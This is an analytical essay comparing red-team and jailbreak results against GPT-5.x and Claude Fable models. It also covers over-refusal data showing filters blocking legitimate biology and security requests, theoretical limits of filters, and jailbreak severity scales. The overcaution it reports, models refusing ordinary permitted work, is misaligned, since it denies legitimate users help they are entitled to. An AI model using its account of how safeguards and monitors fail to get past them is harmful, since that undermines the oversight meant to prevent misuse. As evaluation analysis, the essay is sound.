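AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the jailbreak drew out forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final system worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

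Other outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that these testers had found and OpenAI had verified. That is evidence that OpenAI fixed known faults, but it doesn't show whether AISI's experts could have broken the launch version in another six hours.

The best-known result for Claude Fable 5, released in June, is the bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside firms also found none that worked on long tasks. AISI, however, "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. The bounty result is misleading without AISI's, which suggests that a few skilled people were making progress quickly.

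In July, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. According to OpenAI, some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The fixes also cut the success rate of the best attack from OpenAI's own automated search to 0%, but that search had evidently not covered every attack AISI's testers could think of.

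The outside results for Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2, depend more on judgement. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It reported 11 candidate breaks but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic decided one of the 11 was permitted work. Six of the others produced no working exploit, and the remaining four produced working exploits only with help from a second, less capable model.

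Anthropic considers these four cases minor because the second model supplied critical steps and Anthropic expects models like it to achieve similar results alone. Giving the second model the same tasks without Fable's help would test this expectation. If it failed, Fable would have contributed materially to the exploits, and the four cases would deserve more weight. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could have weaponized.

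Four private red teams with grey-box access to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to produce help that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. This result is better than GPT-5.6's and is consistent with Astra's much higher refusal rates. However, OpenAI's own searches still found new jailbreaks.

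SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed slightly fewer harmless requests (95.3% versus 99%). It still answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused, though SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that such answers vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

Gray Swan's tracker gives a single biological jailbreak attempt a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest OpenAI model with comparable figures. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. But some requests are probably easy to get answered and others nearly impossible. The 2.9% average could therefore describe safeguards that fail occasionally on every kind of request or safeguards that fail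 often on a few kinds, and these problems need different fixes.

### Opposite results for one model

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. Both results can be right because the tests had little in common.

| Tester of GPT-5.6 | Method | Inside information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated search, over 700,000 GPU hours | Developer's own test | Best attack repaired |
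| Four private red teams | People and programs, over more than a month | Monitor's reasoning and classifier verdicts | OpenAI repaired all findings before launch |
| AISI | Experts, over several rounds | As above, plus exact policy wording | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | None reported | No universal jailbreaks |

The main difference is that AISI's testers could learn from each failure, whereas Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks. Even the combinations their expert chose were the same for every model. A safeguard trained on common techniques could block all 1,500 combinations and still fail against someone who studies its mistakes for an afternoon.

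AISI could also see why an attempt had failed. An outsider who gets a refusal may not know whether the model, a classifier or the safety reasoner caused it. AISI's testers had the classifier verdicts, the monitor's reasoning and the policy it was applying, so they could learn much more from each failure.

Timing probably contributed too. AISI reported its jailbreaks before launch, and OpenAI worked on fixes. FAR.AI's published results are for the models as they were in the week of 13 July, a few days after GPT-5.6 came out, so FAR.AI may have run at least some of its tests against safeguards that AISI had already helped to improve.

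The definitions also differ. FAR.AI's threshold was three-quarters of the requests in a domain, whereas AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had worked on every query supplied, a harder test to pass. If AISI used a similar standard for GPT-5.6, a looser definition can't explain why it found more. But FAR.AI graded answers to set requests, while AISI also tried to get the model through long hacking tasks, and a technique that works for one kind of task may not work for the other.

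FAR.AI's method has one advantage over AISI's: anyone can apply the same attacks to every model. On the two models the method could break, the expert's combinations succeeded in much the same places as random ones, but more often. So for models with weak safeguards, a low-effort random search seems to be a good guide to where the weaknesses are. For models that stop every fixed attack, the method can't show which is stronger or by how much.

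### What a thousand empty hours are worth

The rule of three that FAR.AI used for its cost estimates also works for hours of testing, such as those of the Fable 5 bounty. Treat universal jailbreaks as arriving at random, at a constant average rate of *r* finds per hour of work. The probability of finding none in *T* hours is then

P(0) = e^(−rT)

The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give an empty test 5% of the time. Setting P(0) to 0.05 gives

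r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3.00 / T

For 1,000 hours, this is about 0.003 finds per hour, or one find every 334 hours. If outsiders then spend 5,000 hours attacking the model in its first week, it would not be surprising if they made about 15 finds. A popular product could easily draw that many hours, since it would take only a thousand people trying for five hours each.

| Hours of testing with no find | Highest compatible rate | Finds expected in 5,000 outside hours at that rate |
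|---|---|---|
| 74 | One every 25 hours | 202 |
| 1,000 | One every 334 hours | 15 |
| 3,000 | One every 1,001 hours | 5 |
| 15,000 | One every 5,007 hours | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the true rate could be far lower, or zero. A forecast also depends on what someone believed about the rate before the test. Someone who began by considering every rate equally likely would, after 1,000 hours without a find, expect five finds in the next 5,000 hours and put the chance of at least one at five in six. Someone who began by expecting low rates would give a smaller chance.

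A developer would need much more testing to show that outsiders are unlikely to find even one universal jailbreak. To be 95% confident that the chance of a find in 5,000 hours is below 5%, it would need about 292,000 hours without one, or roughly 146 people working full time for a year. No bounty comes close to that, so a developer can't use one to show that a universal jailbreak won't appear soon after release, only that universal jailbreaks aren't very easy to find. If participants found one every 100 hours on average, the chance of their finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 1 in 22,000.

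All of this assumes that every hour of work is equally useful, which is doubtful. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop. If 500 people had each spent two hours on that model, they would have logged 1,000 hours without anyone working for six. The total hours spent on a bounty therefore provide little evidence about long attacks unless the organiser also reports how those hours were divided among participants.

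The calculation also assumes that outsiders resemble the testers. Many people who attack a new model are less skilled than bounty hunters and would find jailbreaks more slowly, but a few may be more skilled or have more to gain. AISI's results suggest that these differences are large. Experts who find a jailbreak within hours are working faster than the bounty's results would have allowed for its own participants, had both groups faced the same system. If so, the average rate matters less than whether one very skilled attacker tries.

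People also do not work independently. Testers who have all read the same papers will try many of the same ideas, so 1,000 hours of their work may test far fewer distinct approaches than 1,000 hours of independent work would. But after release, attackers share what they learn, and one partial success can shorten the search for everyone else. The 15 finds could also be the same jailbreak discovered 15 times, which a developer could fix with a single repair.

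The system may also change between the test and the release. Stricter classifiers would lower the rate, while a change to reduce false alarms could raise it. Bans would slow outsiders relative to testers who didn't face them. Some attackers will keep what they find secret, so a first week with no reported breaks would not prove that nobody had succeeded.

These errors skew the estimate in different directions, and correcting for all of them would take information that developers rarely publish. The figure of 15 is still useful for checking claims. A developer who says that 1,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak make one unlikely in the first week is relying on something other than those hours, such as confidence in the design or the monitoring, and should explain what it is.

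### What would make results comparable

Testers would first need to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. In a footnote to the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic defined it as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". In its first screen for GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked only whether an attack produced forbidden output on multiple examples, with longer tests to follow. A jailbreak that works on eight requests in ten but makes the answers somewhat worse would pass OpenAI's first screen, and FAR.AI would call it universal, but it would arguably not meet Anthropic's definition.

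Anthropic's draft severity scale might help with this. It would add up scores for the four criteria described earlier to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers could raise the calculated level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools would be level 0, whatever else it does.

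The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but less useful for comparing safeguards. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the safeguards would have failed in the same way. A jailbreak also gets a lower score if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, which makes sense for judging the immediate danger but has nothing to do with how well the safeguards held. Testers would also need to publish the underlying facts, such as how many tasks the jailbreak worked on and how well the model performed them.

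Someone also has to decide whether a reported jailbreak meets the definition. Anthropic has opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it reviews the reports itself. According to Kovacs, Anthropic reviewed the hacker's claim from June and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. This may well be right, but an independent reviewer with access to the same records could have reached a verdict that the hacker's supporters would find easier to accept.

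Reports should also describe the testers' access and skill, ideally including the hours each person worked, their longest sustained effort, their results on earlier models, and what they could see of the safeguards. Even computing time is hard to compare without such details. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU hours for part of its automated testing of Astra and more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the Astra figure leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, so we can't conclude that OpenAI tested Astra less.

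An institute such as AISI could give two equally skilled teams the same model, one with inside information and one without. The difference in how long they take to break the safeguards would show how much the information helps. OpenAI's case for GPT-5.6 depends on that difference being large, which outsiders currently have to take on trust.

Attackers have had the least time to study the last repair before a launch, and AISI never got to verify the one made to GPT-5.5. A developer could avoid this by freezing the safeguards for a week or two before release and letting the testers who broke the previous version try again. They should try new jailbreaks as well as the old ones, since a repair can block one attack without removing the weakness behind it. If they found a serious fault, the launch would have to wait, which is presumably why companies don't like to work this way.

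When a test changes, older models need retesting too. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced some of the tasks in its automated attacker test and improved the grading, then reran the test on Fable 5 and two other models. Under the same conditions, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Finally, developers would have to publish the tests that broke their safeguards. Suppose a company commissions ten tests, each with an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak. At least one test will almost certainly find none, and if the company publishes only that one, readers will learn almost nothing. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, since it published AISI's successful attacks on the system. But readers need to know how many tests were run to judge how much a clean result means. Companies could list the hours spent on each test, the access testers had and the outcome without telling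 attackers how to break in.

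## Whether harmful requests can be told apart from legitimate ones

Safeguards have to stop attackers and let legitimate requests through, which is hard when harmful and legitimate requests look alike. If the two differ in ways a classifier can learn, a better classifier can stop more attackers while blocking fewer legitimate users, such as virologists. Otherwise, the developer has to decide how many legitimate requests to block in order to stop more harmful ones, or get information about the user that isn't in the request.

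### One request, two kinds of user

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. An attacker can build on such code, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often use it to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work, but the US government responded to the same findings with export controls.

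In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Two examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware; denial-of-service attacks | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its security; writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
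| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Installing security updates; checking logs for signs of a break-in | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, so blocking them hinders defenders relatively little. Defenders do regularly practise techniques for evading detection, but Anthropic blocks these anyway because of the harm they can do. For high-risk dual use, the company says that who is doing the work, and under what authorisation, separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. A request seldom contains reliable evidence of either, because an attacker can falsely claim to be a tester with the network owner's permission.

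The rule on finding software flaws was especially hard to apply. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not those that only Fable could. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it, so a classifier can only estimate the difficulty. Which flaws Fable may find also changes whenever a competitor's model improves. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing the model to look for flaws, but still redirects requests to write exploits, test networks by breaking in, or scan compiled programs.

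### The price of the safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how suspicious a request looks, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks it. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks to catch more harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during "routine coding and debugging tasks".

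Moussouris objected to this in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. She would keep some safeguards but remove those most likely to obstruct defenders. Her post doesn't measure how much time defenders lose, so it is better evidence of who is hindered than of how much.

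The most quoted figure is Anthropic's launch estimate that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News, a security news site, pointed out that this includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper bound on the false alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or exploits. If 4% of sessions trigger a fallback and 5% of all sessions belong to people in the affected fields, those people could lose access to the model in up to four out of five of their sessions.

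A small pseudonymous test from around the launch found just this kind of concentration. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes putting 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
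| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. None of the computer security questions were blocked, but there were only fifteen, so the true blocking rate could be as high as 18%. Exam questions are also unlike the hands-on work that security staff do.

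Anthropic had trained the classifier to block nearly all biology, so the biology result was mostly intended, though the test's write-up calls it a misfire. Retraining can reduce a classifier's mistakes, but if the rule is too broad, a more accurate classifier will only enforce it more thoroughly.

### Why Fable 5 blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the decision with two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm could describe their work in the same terms, and Anthropic worried about sophisticated attackers, including states, who know how to do this.

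The company had also found that the model's useful skills were hard to separate from its dangerous ones. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, and outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Compared with such a delay, the broad block did biologists little harm, since they could still use Opus, and everyone else got the new model sooner. This argument for the block weakens the longer it lasts, because Anthropic has had more time to build a better classifier.

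On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the block by revising the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, with advice from internal and external experts. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic continues to advise against using any Fable model for professional biology or drug development.

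Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That claim is narrower than the one in August, and it could be true even if a virologist noticed no change. The same announcement reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of that drop came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws. When a developer permits something it used to block, its count of false alarms falls even if the classifier is no better at recognising attackers.

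When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that blocking roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity could inconvenience legitimate users, but it didn't publish how much of the additional blocked activity was legitimate. The increase probably reflects a mix of better detection, a broader rule and more mistakes.

In biology, Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on safety but refused far fewer harmless prompts. OpenAI's scores for four models, restated as failure rates, show how the balance between safety and over-refusal has changed.

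| Model | Unsafe answers to severe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 then removed most of those refusals with almost no loss of safety, so OpenAI must have made the model better at telling the prompts apart. The change from GPT-5.5 to Sol looks more like a tradeoff, with about 15 more unsafe answers and 72 fewer wrongful refusals for every 1,000 prompts of each kind. These scores cover only the model, so the tradeoff may be worthwhile if the separate monitor catches most of the additional unsafe answers.

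### What legitimate users lose

The best evidence from real security work concerns older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models, which dated from 2024, refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive or deliberately vague answers. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a computer harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about logs.

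Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as requests without them. Requests in which students stated that they had authorisation were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statements from the requests that had contained them, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure to take authorisation into account. It is a poor result, since an honest explanation shouldn't count against the user. But unless the developer has vetted the user, the explanation should count only slightly in the user's favour, because an attacker can easily type the same sentence.

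A biology test suggests that newer filters also react to how a request sounds. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task, similar to antivenom work, was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

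Refusal rates on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.91) across the 16 combinations. The systems that refused more were therefore stricter in general, rather than better at recognising danger. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

The test is deliberately hard for filters, because its authors wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid suspicious words and filled the routine ones with them. Real attackers may be less careful about their wording. The authors also don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe, so a cautious developer could defend refusing some of them.

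Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will do better than filters if they can reason about the biology. When asked to judge each task instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of routine tasks, compared with 4% when asked to perform them. Asking for a judgement seems to have made the model more likely to refuse tasks in general, rather than better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. The samples were small because the filters had blocked many of the tasks.

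More encouragingly, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that developers can increase refusals of dangerous biology questions without refusing more harmless ones, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Most of the models answered the large majority of harmless questions. These findings are consistent with the results for concealed hazards if danger is much easier to recognise in a direct question than in a long task with data attached.

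Biologists who are refused by one model may turn to another. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, gave answers that Quick graded at 85%, above the 75% he gave Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer took under four minutes and cost five cents.

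This was one question, graded by the person who wrote it. Still, the refusal led two legitimate researchers to use open models, which anyone can run without monitoring, and it can't have kept much from an attacker, who could have asked the same models.

Refusal counts don't directly measure how much work is lost. A student who rephrases a question loses a minute, but an automated agent that is refused halfway through repairing a server may stop. It is also hard to compare companies. Developers compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests, but *RefusalBench* (2026) found no shared evidence for their claims about scientific work.

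### Eighty attackers among 40,000 flags

Even an accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. In an invented example, a developer handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 80% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the others:

- Malicious sessions flagged: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- Innocent sessions flagged: 0.04 × 999,900 = 39,996

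The classifier flags about 40,000 sessions, of which only about 1 in 500 is malicious. It also misses 20 malicious sessions, and reviewing the flagged sessions will not find them.

If the developer banned every flagged user, it would ban about 500 innocent people for each attacker. If staff instead spent five minutes reviewing each flagged session, they would need about 3,300 hours, or 42 hours for each malicious session they found. This assumes they recognise every malicious session they review. But reviewers read the same ambiguous words as the classifier, and after hundreds of innocent sessions in a row they may well dismiss a malicious one.

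Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few attackers.

| Malicious sessions caught | Innocent sessions flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 40,076 | 1 in 501 |
| 100% | 4% | 40,096 | 1 in 401 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 4,080 | 1 in 51 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 580 | 1 in 7 |

At the lowest rate, which is about what Anthropic reported for the narrower Constitutional Classifiers++, human review becomes practical.

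A developer can also wait for repeated flags before acting. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 users with ten sessions each, and ten of the users are attackers. The developer bans anyone whom the classifier flags in at least five sessions. If the flags are independent, this rule catches almost all ten attackers and bans only about two innocent people.

False alarms aren't independent, because someone like a virologist asks about viruses every day. If all the false alarms fell on the 4% of users who work in sensitive fields, the same rule would ban about 4,000 innocent people along with the ten attackers. Real traffic lies somewhere between full independence and this full concentration, but a rule based on repeated flags will always tend to pick out people in certain professions as well as criminals. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason, and has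 expanded its vetting programmes to give legitimate security workers another route to access.

A developer can therefore send a flagged question to a weaker model on weak evidence, because doing so does little harm if the user is innocent. The developer needs much stronger evidence to ban the user.

### What filters can't guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter could completely separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. One of their two arguments uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. As they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes a computer with unlimited memory.

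Their other, more practical argument is that a user can assemble a harmful project from parts that are each harmless and permitted, a risk OpenAI also includes in its threat model for Astra. They conclude that filtering can't guarantee safety unless it severely restricts what the model is useful for.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned this into something measurable. They ask how much a set of answers, taken together, improves an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If *p* is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer beforehand, and *q* the probability afterwards, then

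leakage = q × log(q / p)

Multiplying by *q* keeps trivial gains from looking serious. An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% both become nine times as confident, but only the first has learned anything usable. The formula scores the first change 100 times higher.

The paper then proves that any defence which limits the total leakage must also make the model less useful to legitimate users, wherever the developer sets the limit. The proof assumes that malicious and legitimate users want some of the same information.

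Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion from cryptography. Their main theorem assumes:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- The filter's designers can send the model prompts and read its answers, but can't inspect its inner workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation, and cryptographers generally believe that they are possible.

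Under these assumptions, there are models for which no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. There is a similar result for filters that read the model's answers. In some cases, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, because judging whether an answer is harmful is too hard.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that vulnerabilities that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts. Current systems also don't meet one of the theorem's assumptions, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The result is a good reason not to rely on a small, separate filter alone, but it can't show how often a particular system will fail.

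Developers can reply to all of these arguments that safeguards can make misuse harder without catching every harmful request. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring.

This is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect filter is worthless, but it depends on attackers being flagged more often than honest users over time, and dividing up a project narrows that difference. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's well-disguised requests and 4% of requests from honest users in the same field. After 60 requests, it will have flagged 95% of the attackers at least once, but also 91% of the honest users.

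Monitoring can hinder an attacker much more if the attacker's project includes a step with little legitimate use, such as the activities in Anthropic's prohibited category. The attacker must then ask for something that honest users rarely request, do that step without the model, or find a jailbreak. When every step is also part of somebody's ordinary job, as in much of virology and security testing, reading the requests more closely helps little, and the developer needs to know more about the person making them.

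## What should happen when a bypass is found after release

However well a developer tests its safeguards, people will find ways past them after release. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If every bypass meant withdrawing the model, no capable model could stay on the market. So someone has to judge how serious each bypass is, often within days and with poor information. The US government and Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, before the industry had agreed on any way to measure severity.

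### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and demonstrate an exploit for one. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable.

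On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their software. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

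The two sides disagree about what led to the order. CNAS says the department stepped in because Anthropic had not promptly repaired the safeguards and taken the model offline. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS names no officials for either point, so it is unclear who asked Anthropic to do what, or how long the company had to respond. Anthropic said at the time that it had only "verbal evidence" of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If so, it would have struggled to train a classifier against the technique straight away, though it could have switched the model off, as it did on 12 June.

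Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on older models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who called the requests defensive, had received the findings from Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), she said the company was not paying her.

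The officials still had a reasonable case for acting quickly. In April, Anthropic called this class of model too dangerous for general release. In June, it was selling one, relying on safeguards to make it safe enough, and a credible company bypassed them almost immediately. Officials couldn't know how much further the technique would go, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing it down. But running a handful of prompts on older models should take days at most, so this argument supports a short suspension much better than a long one.

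The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that assessment includes the old safeguards, the department shut down a model that its own experts considered very well protected.

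### Scoring a bypass from 0 to 4

After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed a shared scale of jailbreak severity to give developers and governments a common basis for debate. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic is developing CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

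| Axis | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | Existing tools already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work within a try or two | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
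| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Two of the axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. If a jailbreak produces many exploits but only a few work, its capability gain is lower because the attacker needs hacking expertise to identify the ones that work.

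The reviewers add up the four scores, and the total determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0 because it gives attackers nothing new.

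Reviewers can't lower the resulting level, but they might raise it if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another known problem, or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself. The rule is less strict than it looks because the same reviewers choose the four scores, so a reviewer who wanted a lenient result could give a low score for capability gain.

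Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how these rules combine. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked only on that flaw, its breadth score would have been zero, keeping the total down. But a reviewer could have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

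Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without a repair if a competitor releases a model that does the same thing freely. The same moving baseline weakens the added-danger standard. A rating can also rise, since a secret technique becomes easier to discover when somebody leaks it. Developers would need to rescore open findings whenever the available tools or the secrecy of the technique changed.

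By Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would be a CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tried could do the same work. The first time the US government took an AI model offline would then have been over a jailbreak at the bottom of the scale. Officials might not have accepted that score, but to dispute it they would have had to name something the technique let the model do that older models could not.

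Another problem is that adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first gives expert-level help against a single target to someone who has worked hard and kept the method secret, which might be all a hostile intelligence service wants, while the second gives a little help to more people. The reviewer can correct this by raising the level, but only if they choose to.

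CNAS has proposed a rival scale with four axes. Universality and diffusion are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting help is. The fourth axis, depth, is new. It records whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out itself. Depth matters a lot if serious cyberattacks take hundreds of steps, as OpenAI assumes. CNAS would also have government agencies rather than the developer do the scoring.

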